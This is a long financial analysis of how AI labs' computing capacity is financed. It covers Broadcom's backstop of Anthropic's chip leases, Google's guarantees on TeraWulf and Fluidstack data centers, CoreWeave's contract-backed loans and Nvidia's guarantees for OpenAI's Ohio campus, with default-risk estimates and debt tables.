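At June's price, the platform's 20 gigawatts would need about $700 billion of chips. If Broadcom supported 69 percent of that, as it did in October, it would be promising about $480 billion. It wouldn't owe the whole amount at once, because some leases would run down before others began. But Broadcom (2026) reported free cash flow of $13.7 billion for the quarter that ended in early August. At that pace it would generate about $55 billion a year, and $480 billion is nearly nine times that. To reach 20 gigawatts, the labs would have to borrow much more on their own credit or find other guarantors.

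### Would another customer rent the chips?

Lenders would need Broadcom's backstop much less if another company would rent Anthropic's racks at the same price. Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, quoted at length in *Datacenter Financing*, a discussion on an investors' forum, presented this argument as a negotiation between developers and lenders. The developers say that every AI company is short of computing power, so whoever displaces Anthropic will want its chips, and that even if nobody rents them, somebody will buy them.

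Levine thought neither argument was bad, but he replied that if Anthropic stops paying, the chips may well be worthless too. Lenders therefore want a large company to promise to buy the chips at a fixed price, which is in effect what Broadcom did.

Which side is right depends on why Anthropic fails. If it loses its customers to OpenAI or Google, that competitor will need more chips, and another company could quickly take over the racks. Oracle renewed and resold capacity in 2026 for 20 percent more than before, which supports the developers' view in this case. If Anthropic fails because businesses are spending less on AI, or because cheaper models do the same work with fewer chips, rents and resale prices will fall just as the racks come up for sale.

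Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, says in the school's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* that several labs could fail at about the same time. Their lenders would then all be selling used chips at once, and each sale would reduce what the other lenders recovered.

Losses in a default depend on its cause. Suppose half of possible defaults come from competition, and the racks then sell for $32 billion, while the other half come from weak demand, and the racks sell for $15 billion. Broadcom would pay nothing in the first case and $15 billion in the second, for an average of $7.5 billion. It would pay $6.5 billion if the racks always sold for the average price of $23.5 billion. Junior lenders would recover $1 billion on average and lose 78 percent of their money. With that loss instead of 60 percent, the 2.75-point gap would imply a default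 probability of about 3.5 percent a year.

TPUs may also be harder to sell or lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips, because fewer companies have built their software around them. Google is the obvious buyer, but it would have a strong bargaining position if few others were interested. Moving racks costs money, so a new customer would probably want to use them where they are, which would require an agreement with Fluidstack and the owners of the buildings.

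Hepp says that faster designs displace AI chips every two or three years and that nobody yet knows what a used chip is worth. Cape Fear Advisors found that none of the companies' filings gives a resale value for these racks. The lenders are relying on the debt shrinking at least as fast as the racks lose value.

The table compares the two, using the same five equal installments as before. It assumes the racks cost $35.3 billion and lose value evenly over either four or six years.

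| Years since all racks were in place | Debt remaining | Racks' value, four-year life | Racks' value, six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $34.5 billion | $35.3 billion | $35.3 billion |
| 1 | $28.4 billion | $26.5 billion | $29.4 billion |
| 2 | $21.9 billion | $17.7 billion | $23.5 billion |
| 3 | $15.0 billion | $8.8 billion | $17.7 billion |
| 4 | $7.7 billion | $0 | $11.8 billion |

If the racks last six years, they are always worth more than the debt, and all lenders would be repaid after a default in an orderly market. If they last four years, they are worth less than the debt from the first year on, and the gap grows to $7.7 billion by the fourth. The junior lenders would absorb losses first, and Broadcom would cover the rest. The racks' value roughly matches the debt if the chips last a little over five years. They could last that long while computing power is scarce enough for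 customers to keep using old chips, but a fall in demand would probably shorten their useful life.

### How much Broadcom has promised

Broadcom's operating cash flow was $14.2 billion in the quarter that ended in early August, so about six months of cash flow would cover the full $29 billion. The October deal adds about $43.5 billion, bringing the combined maximum to roughly $72.5 billion, or about 15 months of cash flow. These figures exclude anything Broadcom recovers from the racks. If the racks in both deals sold for half of the supported debt, Broadcom would owe about half as much.

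Broadcom's existing debts leave it room to pay. It owed $66.7 billion in May, but only about $0.5 billion of that falls due in fiscal 2027, which began in November 2026, and $5.1 billion in fiscal 2028.

But much of Broadcom's cash flow comes from selling AI chips. Hepp argues that its guarantee is therefore weakest in the conditions that would trigger it. He compares Broadcom to the bond insurers that guaranteed complex debt before the 2008 financial crisis and couldn't pay when many of those guarantees came due at once.

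Broadcom's software income gives a rough measure of what the company could pay if it made no profit from chips. The software business earned $5.6 billion of operating income in the quarter that ended on 3 May, before interest, taxes and some shared costs such as share-based pay. At that rate, Broadcom would need about 15 months to cover $29 billion and more than three years to cover $72.5 billion. It would have to borrow, but it would still have a profitable business to borrow against. The comparison with bond insurers therefore looks too harsh for the June deal alone, though it becomes more apt with each new guarantee.

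Broadcom would also have to pay its suppliers. In May it had $128.1 billion of unconditional purchase commitments, mainly for inventory, with $55.2 billion due in fiscal 2027 and $72.9 billion in fiscal 2028. The report doesn't break these down by customer. In a normal year Broadcom sells what it orders at a profit. If demand collapsed and a quarter of the fiscal 2027 orders went unsold, it would have spent nearly $14 billion on unwanted parts while also paying Anthropic's lenders.

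In an April filing quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, Broadcom said Anthropic's use of the planned capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success."

Campbell and Pau wrote in The Information that the June deal was a risky way to boost demand for Broadcom's chips. They compared it with Nvidia's financing of its own customers, but noted that Broadcom has less money to fall back on. Moody's was less concerned and described Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies. It did warn that the risk would grow if Broadcom did several such deals in a short time, and the October deal came less than five months after the first.

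Broadcom has a good commercial reason to take the risk. If Anthropic has a 4.6 percent chance of defaulting each year and a default would cost Broadcom $15 billion, the expected loss is about $690 million a year. Broadcom's chip business made 62 cents of operating profit per dollar of revenue in the quarter to May, before shared costs. If the June deal brought in $10 billion of revenue at half that margin, the profit would cover more than four years of expected losses. But Broadcom would earn the profit early and take any loss all at once, so its results will look best before it is clear how much the guarantees will cost.

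Besides the guarantees, Broadcom's exposure to Anthropic includes a loan of up to $42 billion for leasing chips, which Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus (Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, since Broadcom is also its supplier. The loan carries 9 percent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid it after five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

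Adding the $42 billion to the $72.5 billion would count some of the same risk twice, because rent paid with Broadcom's money also reduces the debt that Broadcom guarantees. If Anthropic borrows $1 billion from Broadcom to pay rent to an SPV, and the SPV uses it all to repay senior lenders, Broadcom's guarantee shrinks by $1 billion. But Anthropic now owes Broadcom $1 billion plus interest, so Broadcom's risk has not fallen.

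## Anthropic's data centers, Fluidstack and Google's backstop

Developers are taking out separate loans to build the data centers for the chips that Anthropic leases with Broadcom's support. Until those data centers open, nobody owes rent and Google's guarantees aren't in effect. Lenders depend on the developers to finish construction, and some of the developers are small companies that used to mine bitcoin.

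### Five sites

At each site, a developer provides land, permits and a power connection, and sets up a project company. The project company borrows money, builds the data center and rents the space to Fluidstack. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the capacity. If Fluidstack stops paying rent, Google covers part of the loss, much as Nvidia does for some of OpenAI's capacity.

Epoch AI identified about $15.2 billion of debt at five sites with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. The last column divides each site's debt by its capacity.

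| Site | Developer | Capacity | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
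| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 million |

River Bend and Meridian Arc borrowed over 50 percent more per megawatt than the other three. Higher building costs may explain part of the difference. River Bend's bonds also have an investment-grade rating, which usually lets a developer borrow a larger share of the cost.

Fluidstack, the tenant at Abernathy, Texas, is becoming the site's main owner. TeraWulf and Fluidstack formed the joint venture there in October 2025, with a 25-year lease and about $1.3 billion of support from Google, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Expands AI Infrastructure With $9.5 Billion Fluidstack Joint Venture* (2025). In July 2026, TeraWulf agreed to sell its 50.1 percent stake to a group led by Fluidstack, as ICT Business' *Anthropic Signs $19 Billion US Data Center Deal with TeraWulf* reported. Lenders normally benefit when the developer and the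 tenant can fail independently. After the sale, trouble at Fluidstack could both delay construction and stop the rent payments.

### The Lake Mariner bonds

In October 2025, TeraWulf's subsidiary WULF Compute sold $3.2 billion of bonds to finance part of the construction at Lake Mariner, in western New York. The bonds pay 7.75 percent and mature in 2030. The interest comes to about $248 million a year, compared with about $140 million of revenue for all of TeraWulf in 2024, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Prices Record $3.2B Bond Deal at 7.75%* (2025). TeraWulf can't pay the interest from its old business, so the bondholders need the new buildings to open and earn rent.

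Fluidstack will rent each building for ten years from delivery and can extend twice, by five years each time. TeraWulf expected these leases to bring in about $670 million a year, or $565 million after running costs, according to Quartr's *TeraWulf (WULF) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026). If TeraWulf repaid the bonds in equal installments over ten years, it would owe about $472 million a year, giving a coverage ratio of 1.20, slightly better than Hyperion's 1.15.

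But the bonds fall due in 2030, long before the leases end. If TeraWulf collects four full years of income by then and spends all of it on the debt, it will still owe about $1.8 billion. It will have to refinance that amount at whatever rate lenders charge then, and they will probably review Anthropic's finances again before agreeing.

Google agreed to guarantee about $3.2 billion, including $1.4 billion added when Fluidstack decided to rent a third building. In return, Google received warrants for about 14 percent of TeraWulf, according to TipRanks' *TeraWulf announces Fluidstack expansion with 160 MW CB-5 lease*. The warrants gave Google the right to buy shares at a set price close to zero. TeraWulf's market value was $5.25 billion when the bond sale closed, according to *Terawulf completes $3.2 billion senior secured notes offering for data center expansion* (2025), so the warrants were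 worth roughly $700 million. TeraWulf's shareholders therefore gave up more than 20 cents for each dollar that Google guaranteed.

Investors placed more than $10 billion of orders for the bonds. Still, Moody's and Fitch rated them Ba2 and BB, two steps below investment grade, according to Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). River Bend's bonds also have Google's support but are rated higher, at BBB-minus, so that support alone doesn't determine the rating. Epoch AI suspects that Lake Mariner's 7.75 percent interest rate reflects possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

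### Before the buildings open

Google's support for each Lake Mariner lease starts when the lease does. Until then, the bondholders are protected by TeraWulf's guarantee that it will complete the buildings and by a first claim on nearly all of WULF Compute's assets. Google also pledged its warrants as collateral until construction ends, according to TipRanks' *TeraWulf announces proposed offering of $3.2B senior secured notes*. The warrants are weak protection if TeraWulf can't finish the project, because its shares would probably collapse.

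If the whole campus opens late, each month of delay costs about $21 million in interest and postpones $47 million of income. Higher construction costs could be a bigger problem. TeraWulf estimated that Abernathy would cost a total of $8 million to $10 million per megawatt. At Lake Mariner's size, that range spans about $750 million.

TeraWulf would have to raise most of such a sum from investors. Its revenue was only about $45 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026). In April, it raised $1.04 billion by selling 54.5 million shares at $19 each. At the 4 November closing price of $11.70, it would have to sell 62 percent more shares to raise the same amount. The value of its completion guarantee therefore depends partly on whether stock investors will still be willing to fund it.

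A developer can also lose time for reasons unrelated to its own work. Texas's governor-elect has pledged a moratorium on data centers. Moadel (2026), in *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*, considered this a particular threat to Cipher, Barber Lake's developer, because all of its planned projects are in the state. Cipher's shares were down 18 percent that day.

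张 reports in *谷歌表外担保规模9个月涨6倍至438亿美元，用“财务兜底”换TPU芯片订单* that in August 2026 Google was backing leases at about ten projects with 2.4 gigawatts of capacity, but that none of the guarantees had taken effect because the sites were unfinished. If a developer had failed that month, its lenders would have had no claim on Google under those guarantees.

### After Fluidstack starts paying

Once a building opens, the bondholders depend on Fluidstack's rent. Fluidstack can probably pay only if Anthropic pays it, and 张 reports that Alphabet's executives assess the final user's credit rather than Fluidstack's when they consider a guarantee. The bondholders also have a claim on a Fluidstack lockbox account, a bank account that a creditor controls so that the tenant can't spend the money first.

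If Fluidstack defaults at Lake Mariner, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt. Suppose seven years of the lease remain, the rent is $670 million a year, and TeraWulf still owes $2.5 billion, the same amount as the termination payment.

If the space were worth 80 percent of the rent to Google, either for its own use or to sublet, taking over the lease would cost it a net $134 million a year, or about $0.9 billion in total, compared with $2.5 billion for the termination payment. If the space were worth only 30 percent, taking over the lease would cost $3.3 billion, so Google would do better to make the termination payment. The two options cost the same when the space is worth about 47 percent of the rent.

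The bondholders would get their money in either case, but TeraWulf's outcome depends on Google's choice. If Google takes over the lease, TeraWulf keeps collecting rent. If Google makes the termination payment, TeraWulf owns empty buildings and has to find a tenant in a market so weak that Google preferred to pay $2.5 billion rather than take over the lease.

TeraWulf would at least have no debt on those buildings. It might owe Google something in return, since Google's parent company, Alphabet (2026), says in its second-quarter report that equity or cash from the other parties may offset part of a termination payment.

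### What the builder still risks

Google's $3.2 billion backstop is about enough to repay the Lake Mariner bonds, but it is less than half of the $6.7 billion in rent Fluidstack has agreed to pay over ten years. TeraWulf bears most of the risk on the remaining rent. It also pays for construction overruns and for interest during delays, unless its contracts pass those costs to a builder or supplier.

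TeraWulf's profit depends heavily on what happens when the leases end. If the debt is repaid in equal installments over ten years, payments would take about $4.7 billion of the $5.65 billion the campus is expected to earn after running costs. That would leave about $0.9 billion to cover TeraWulf's own investment. To make much more than that, TeraWulf needs Fluidstack to extend the leases or another tenant to replace it. The buildings may be out of date by the mid-2030s, and TeraWulf has no tenant guaranteeing their value, as Hyperion's owners do.

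### Google's promise in Kentucky

Anthropic rents directly from TeraWulf at the developer's next campus, on the site of a former aluminum smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky. In July 2026, Anthropic signed 20-year leases for three buildings with about 401 megawatts of capacity, worth about $19 billion in rent. Fluidstack has no part in the leases, so lenders don't face the risk that Fluidstack fails while Anthropic is still paying.

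In March, before this campus had a tenant, TeraWulf arranged a 364-day loan of up to $500 million for its construction, according to a company filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. If no tenant had signed, TeraWulf would have had to repay the loan without rent from the site.

On 4 November, TeraWulf disclosed that Google had agreed to support the three leases. TeraWulf expects to deliver the buildings in stages between late 2027 and the second quarter of 2028, but Google's support for each lease starts only when its last data hall opens. Anthropic could be using and paying for most of a building before Google guarantees any of the rent. If construction stopped with one hall unfinished, that lease's guarantee might never take effect.

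Google's guarantee ends once Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months, which TeraWulf expects in 2028, according to *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal 2026). If TeraWulf is right, Google could be responsible for the rent for less than a year of a 20-year lease. Lenders would then rely on Anthropic alone, and a later downgrade would hurt them unless the agreement restores Google's support.

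TeraWulf's forecast looks optimistic, since bond investors were expecting a rating in the BB range in October and November 2026. A slower upgrade would keep Google's guarantee in place longer, which is an advantage for lenders.

Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, found another condition in TeraWulf's filed form of agreement. For the first six years, Google has to keep supporting a lease as long as Anthropic devotes 50 percent or more of its power allotment there to Google's chips. If Anthropic switched mostly to another company's chips, lenders could therefore lose some of their protection even if Anthropic was paying its rent on time.

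In early December, TeraWulf was preparing to sell about $5 billion of high-yield bonds and add about $1 billion of its own money to pay for construction. A month earlier, it had estimated development costs at $4 billion to $4.5 billion. The roughly $6 billion total covers power infrastructure and may include interest during construction, which would be about $390 million a year at Lake Mariner's rate.

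The project has a comfortable margin if it opens on time. Rent averages $950 million a year, and about $800 million would be left if running costs take the same share of rent as at Lake Mariner. Repaying $5 billion evenly over 20 years at 7.75 percent would cost about $500 million a year, which gives a coverage ratio of 1.6. The ratio would be lower in the early years if the rent rises over time, as it does at Abernathy.

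That margin doesn't help during construction. A six-month delay to the whole campus would add about $194 million in interest, more than TeraWulf's annual revenue at its recent pace. In November, TeraWulf signed a construction contract with Fluor, a large engineering company, which should reduce the risk of delay. Moadel still concluded that TeraWulf and its lenders bear the construction risk.

If the leases are among the Anthropic commitments that come with conditions or termination rights, a long delay could mean losing the tenant as well as months of rent.

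### What Google gains by stepping in

Google's guarantees let it take over a defaulting tenant's lease and either use the data center itself or sublet it. It wouldn't have to wait two or three years for a new building or compete for a power connection. If rents had risen since the tenant signed, Google would get the space for less than the market price.

By taking over all three leases in Kentucky, for example, Google would save $190 million a year if similar space cost 20 percent more, but would overpay by $380 million a year if it cost 40 percent less. As with the chips, Google's loss would depend on why Anthropic had failed.

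Brinsa argues that such guarantees look like insurance while AI revenue arrives on time and more like ownership when it doesn't. That is a fair description of the data center space, which Google could control without having built it. The chips belong to another company and secure other loans, but once Google held the lease, a buyer would need its agreement to leave them in place. That would help Google if it wanted to buy the chips cheaply, at the expense of Broadcom and the junior chip lenders.

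Google also expects to profit even if no one defaults. It calculates that future chip sales will bring in far more than the guarantees could cost, according to two people cited by 张. In Kentucky, Google receives a fee from Anthropic and TeraWulf instead of warrants, so TeraWulf's shareholders give up none of their stake.

### How the guarantees appear in Google's accounts

Alphabet accounts for these guarantees as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether somebody else defaults. It reports both the most it might have to pay and a much smaller liability, which estimates the guarantees' value given the chance of default and Google's right to reuse the space. The December and March figures come from the first-quarter report by Alphabet (2026).

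| Date | Maximum payments | Liability on the balance sheet | Liability as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $16.9 billion | $69 million | 0.4% |
| 31 March 2026 | $28.4 billion | $339 million | 1.2% |
| 30 June 2026 | $43.8 billion | $815 million | 1.9% |

*Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) reports that the maximum reached $48.0 billion by the end of September and that Alphabet had promised another $27.7 billion of guarantees. The $27.7 billion may include the Kentucky agreements, which TeraWulf disclosed a few days after that report.

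This treatment is more informative than Meta's at Hyperion because Alphabet records an estimated cost from the start and includes later changes to that estimate in its profit. In the second quarter, Alphabet reported a $70 million gain on the guarantees even though the liability more than doubled. The larger liability therefore seems to come from new agreements rather than higher expected losses on existing ones.

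The liability still looks small compared with what chip lenders charge for Anthropic's risk. The interest rate on their junior notes implied about a 21 percent chance of default over five years. At that probability, a liability equal to 1.9 percent of Alphabet's maximum exposure would mean that Alphabet expected to lose only about 9 percent of that exposure in a default. Its losses would be that low only if Google could fill the buildings quickly. Alphabet may also consider a default less likely than the notes' interest rate implies.

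Alphabet can afford the guarantees. At the end of June, it held about $242 billion in cash and marketable securities, including $80 billion of SpaceX shares that it couldn't yet freely sell. Its signed and promised guarantees total $75.7 billion, less than half of the $162 billion it held apart from those shares. But Alphabet's finances have tightened. Its debt rose from $23.6 billion to $98 billion in a year, and its free cash flow in the second quarter was negative for the first time since it went public.

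If Anthropic failed, Alphabet would also lose money outside the guarantees. In June, Alphabet valued one group of its shares in private companies at $124.3 billion, most of it in a single unnamed company, probably Anthropic. Losing that investment could cost Alphabet more than paying every guarantee in full, though it wouldn't require Alphabet to pay any cash.

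## OpenAI's capacity from CoreWeave and the Nvidia-backed Ohio campus

OpenAI also gets computing power without a hyperscaler in between. CoreWeave borrows to buy chips and rents them to OpenAI. In Ohio, the developer SB Energy is building a campus for OpenAI to lease, and the chipmaker Nvidia has promised to cover part of the loss if OpenAI stops paying.

### How CoreWeave borrows against a contract

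In 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy up to $22.4 billion of computing power from CoreWeave. CoreWeave buys the chips for such a contract with a delayed-draw term loan, which lets it borrow in stages as the servers arrive. A subsidiary typically owns the servers, holds the customer's contract and owes the debt. If the subsidiary stops paying, the lenders can take both the servers and the contract.

The customer's payments go into an account that CoreWeave can't spend from freely. For one $3.1 billion loan, a filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha lists a depository bank, which usually holds such accounts. In a typical loan of this kind, the money pays for power and other running costs first, then interest and principal, and CoreWeave keeps the rest.

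Suppose a customer owes $100 million a month, running costs are $25 million and the lenders are due $60 million. CoreWeave keeps the remaining $15 million. If the customer pays only $80 million, CoreWeave gets nothing and the lenders are $5 million short. CoreWeave's share can cover a shortfall of up to $15 million, but if the customer stops paying altogether, the lenders are left with used chips to sell or rent out.

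### What a stronger customer is worth

In July 2025, CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan to expand its services for OpenAI (CoreWeave 2025). Its interest rate is 4 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans backed by US government debt, according to The Asset's *CoreWeave closes US$2.6 billion loan for OpenAI commitment*.

CoreWeave paid a much lower interest rate in March 2026, when it borrowed $8.5 billion against contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Secures $8.5B for AI Cloud Expansion* gives the rate as 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, or about 5.9 percent for lenders who wanted a fixed rate.

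| Customer behind the loan | Closed | Amount | Interest above SOFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2025 | $2.6 billion | 4.00 points |
| Meta | March 2026 | $8.5 billion | 2.25 points |
| Two large customers without investment-grade ratings | Between April and August 2026 | $3.1 billion | 4.50 points |

The OpenAI loan costs 1.75 points more than the Meta loan, or about $45 million a year on $2.6 billion. The third loan, whose two customers CoreWeave didn't name, closed within about four months of Meta's. It cost 2.25 points more than Meta's, even after strong demand from lenders let CoreWeave cut the rate by half a point during the sale. Lenders' growing comfort with CoreWeave in the eight months between the OpenAI and Meta loans may therefore not fully explain the difference in their rates.

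If the Meta loan carries no risk, the 2.25-point gap implies a default probability of 3.75 percent a year for the weaker customers, using the same method as for Anthropic's junior chip notes. That is slightly below Anthropic's 4.6 percent.

The amount lenders will advance may matter more to CoreWeave than the rate they charge. At the 90 and 75 percent advances mentioned earlier, $1 billion of servers would require $100 million of CoreWeave's own money for the stronger customer and $250 million for the weaker one.

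Meta's contracts also explain how CoreWeave, whose debt is rated junk, obtained an investment-grade loan. Moody's rated the $8.5 billion loan A3, and DBRS gave it the equivalent grade, according to CoreWeave. That is about three notches below Meta's rating, whereas Hyperion's bonds are only one notch below. The loan's gap is probably wider because Meta pays CoreWeave for a working service. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, somebody would have to keep the servers running before the lenders could collect from Meta.

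CoreWeave borrowed another $2.6 billion in August 2026, in a deal that widened the range of customer contracts it could finance this way, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), which advised the lenders. CoreWeave took out all four loans before the cost of insuring its debt jumped in October, so they don't show what lenders would charge it now.

### Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity

In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia had agreed to buy its unsold computing capacity through April 2032, in an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Nvidia also sold CoreWeave its chips, so the agreement could require Nvidia to rent some of them back.

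The promise is useful to CoreWeave but small compared with its largest contracts. The $6.3 billion equals 28 percent of what OpenAI agreed to buy, or just under $1 billion a year over the whole period. It would help CoreWeave through a weak year or the loss of a modest customer, but it couldn't make up for losing OpenAI.

Nvidia has since made similar but larger promises. Its quarterly report for the period ended 26 July 2026 lists $36 billion of commitments to buy services from AI clouds that purchase its equipment. A cloud company can take back the capacity and sell it to someone else at a better price, which reduces what Nvidia owes. In effect, Nvidia guarantees a minimum price for the capacity, and the cloud company keeps most of the benefit of a higher one. Nvidia didn't name the companies, so it's unclear whether the total includes CoreWeave's agreement.

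*NVIDIA, the Circle Draws In* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that these commitments had fallen to $32 billion by 25 October. They now take effect only after the cloud company has arranged its financing, installed the equipment and had the capacity accepted. A lender considering a loan for an unfinished data center can therefore count on Nvidia only if it is confident the project will open.

### Why lenders turned down Lancaster

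CoreWeave has had more trouble when lenders had to rely on its own credit. In February 2026, Business Insider reported that Blue Owl, the investment firm that owns most of Hyperion, had failed to find lenders for about $4 billion of debt for a data center it was helping to develop for CoreWeave in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. Lenders who looked at the deal turned it down because they were concerned about CoreWeave's credit rating, which was B-plus at S&P, four notches below investment grade.

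At Lancaster, the lenders would have financed a building and relied on CoreWeave's rent for their income. Lenders to the chip subsidiaries have a claim on payments from Meta or OpenAI before CoreWeave can use the money. A building's lenders normally have no such claim, so they would have to compete with CoreWeave's other creditors if the company failed.

Blue Owl replied that the project was fully funded, on time and on budget. If outside lenders hadn't supplied the money, Blue Owl's investors and partners had to, and they now bear the risk that those lenders declined to take. The failed sale shows that even before the sell-off in October, the owner of a strongly rated campus like Hyperion couldn't get the same reception from lenders for a B-plus tenant, though it doesn't prove that CoreWeave couldn't pay the rent.

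### What Nvidia promised in Ohio

The Ohio campus, called PORTS-Pike, is on and around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County. SB Energy, whose investors include SoftBank and OpenAI, plans to build 10 gigawatts of power generation there, enough for 8 gigawatts of computing equipment. OpenAI is to use all 8 gigawatts under a 20-year lease.

SB Energy has to borrow against somebody's credit, and OpenAI has no investment-grade rating. Hoffman (2026) wrote in *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen* that Nvidia is "essentially lending its own" credit, and compared the plan with Broadcom's backstop for Anthropic. S&P rates Nvidia AA, higher than it rates Meta.

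On 17 August, Nvidia (2026) announced support for the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option to extend it to the remaining 3.75 gigawatts. It also said it would invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. In return, the campus will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively. Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026) reported that the guarantees are capped at a combined $105 billion, down from the $250 billion Nvidia had considered. Nvidia's shareholders had objected to the larger figure.

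Nvidia pays only if OpenAI becomes insolvent or misses its lease payments. It then owes any shortfall between a guaranteed minimum value and what the owner recovers by finding a new tenant or selling the site. Meta's guarantee at Hyperion also covers a shortfall below a guaranteed minimum, but Meta uses that campus itself, whereas Nvidia is guaranteeing a campus for its customer.

OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia for anything Nvidia pays under the guarantees. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) points out that this promise applies only after OpenAI has failed to pay its rent. Nvidia might recover something in a bankruptcy, or if OpenAI missed payments and later raised new money, but a lender should give the promise little weight.

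The $105 billion limit is well above the likely construction cost. At the costs estimated earlier for Oracle's campuses, buildings and power equipment for 4.25 gigawatts would cost about $56 billion, or about $70 billion if those estimates apply to the whole power supply and not just the share used by computing equipment. The limit is probably higher because the guarantees also cover some power payments and rent that includes interest.

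S&P's figures give a better idea of what Nvidia might owe. S&P counts the difference between the guaranteed values and its own valuation of the buildings as Nvidia's debt. That adds $4.2 billion in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, rising to about $37.7 billion in fiscal 2032, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The 2032 figure is more than the $33.4 billion of total debt Nvidia had in July 2026, but Nvidia earned $64.9 billion in its most recent quarter.

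The guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating, but Nvidia hasn't disclosed the required level. Lenders would then depend on the tenant's own credit for the remaining years, as with Google's guarantee in Kentucky.

### What is signed and what has started

The companies have announced several deals around the campus, some much firmer than others.

| Arrangement | Status |
|---|---|
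| OpenAI's 20-year lease from SB Energy | Signed by August 2026 |
| Nvidia's guarantees for 4.25 gigawatts, up to $105 billion | Signed in August 2026; not yet in effect |
| Nvidia's support for the other 3.75 gigawatts | Nvidia's choice; no obligation |
| Nvidia's $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy | Announced in August 2026 |
| $500 billion of outside money for Nvidia-based computing | Memoranda; no loans closed by mid-November 2026 |
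| Nvidia's 2025 plan for 10 gigawatts and up to $100 billion of investment in OpenAI | Letter of intent in December 2025 |

Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) confirms the lease, and OpenAI (2026) says it has an agreement to secure about 8 gigawatts. Nvidia's quarterly report mentions leases only for the 4.25 gigawatts that Nvidia supports. The other 3.75 gigawatts may be less certain, since SB Energy would have to finance them without Nvidia's support unless Nvidia uses its option.

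The 2025 plan shows that an announced deal may not be final. Two months after the companies unveiled it, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the companies still hadn't completed a definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* now puts OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 gigawatts, but doesn't separate the orders from the plans.

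By mid-November 2026, the Ohio campus was under construction, and Nvidia had paid nothing under the guarantees. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reported that Kress, by then also interim chief executive, had said the support would apply only once financing, land, power and equipment purchases were underway. Under the stricter condition in Nvidia's quarterly report, each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease for that building begins. Nvidia expects the first of nine construction phases to finish in its fiscal 2029, which starts in early 2028, and the rest of the 4.25 gigawatts by 2030. OpenAI expects construction of the whole campus to last until 2032.

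The construction lenders depend on OpenAI's fundraising well before they receive any of its rent. OpenAI pays only as finished capacity becomes available, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*, so the campus adds little to its bills in 2027. But OpenAI needs new money that year to stay solvent. If it failed before the first building opened, SB Energy would have unfinished buildings and no tenant, and its lenders probably couldn't collect from Nvidia.

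The guarantees don't cover the cost of the chips. Nvidia estimates that one generation of equipment for 4.25 gigawatts would bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, two to three times the likely cost of the buildings. On 10 August, it announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion to help various customers buy such equipment, but it describes the plans as "subject to definitive agreements."

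Nvidia offered to protect lenders against a fall in the chips' value, up to about 25 percent of each deal. Lenders reportedly want more protection, and the first loan may slip into 2027. In October, four of the same six firms committed money to a $40 billion compute lease for SpaceX, relying mainly on SpaceX's own investment-grade credit. Cape Fear Advisors takes this contrast as evidence that these firms will lend freely to a strong borrower, and suggests that weaker customers are held back by their credit rather than by a general reluctance to finance chips.

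### The objection about circular financing

Nvidia's customers need financing to buy its chips, and Nvidia now backs some of that financing with its own credit. Critics call this circular. If OpenAI could lease the campus only because of Nvidia's guarantee, some of Nvidia's future sales depend on Nvidia's own credit. That credit in turn depends on Nvidia's sales, which generate the money it would use to pay the guarantees.

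Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, rejected the criticism. "Is this circular financing? No. OpenAI will pay the lease," he wrote on X, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). This answers one version of the criticism, that Nvidia is giving OpenAI money that returns to Nvidia as revenue. It doesn't address the dependence on Nvidia's credit, which matters because SB Energy's lenders need to know who will pay if OpenAI can't.

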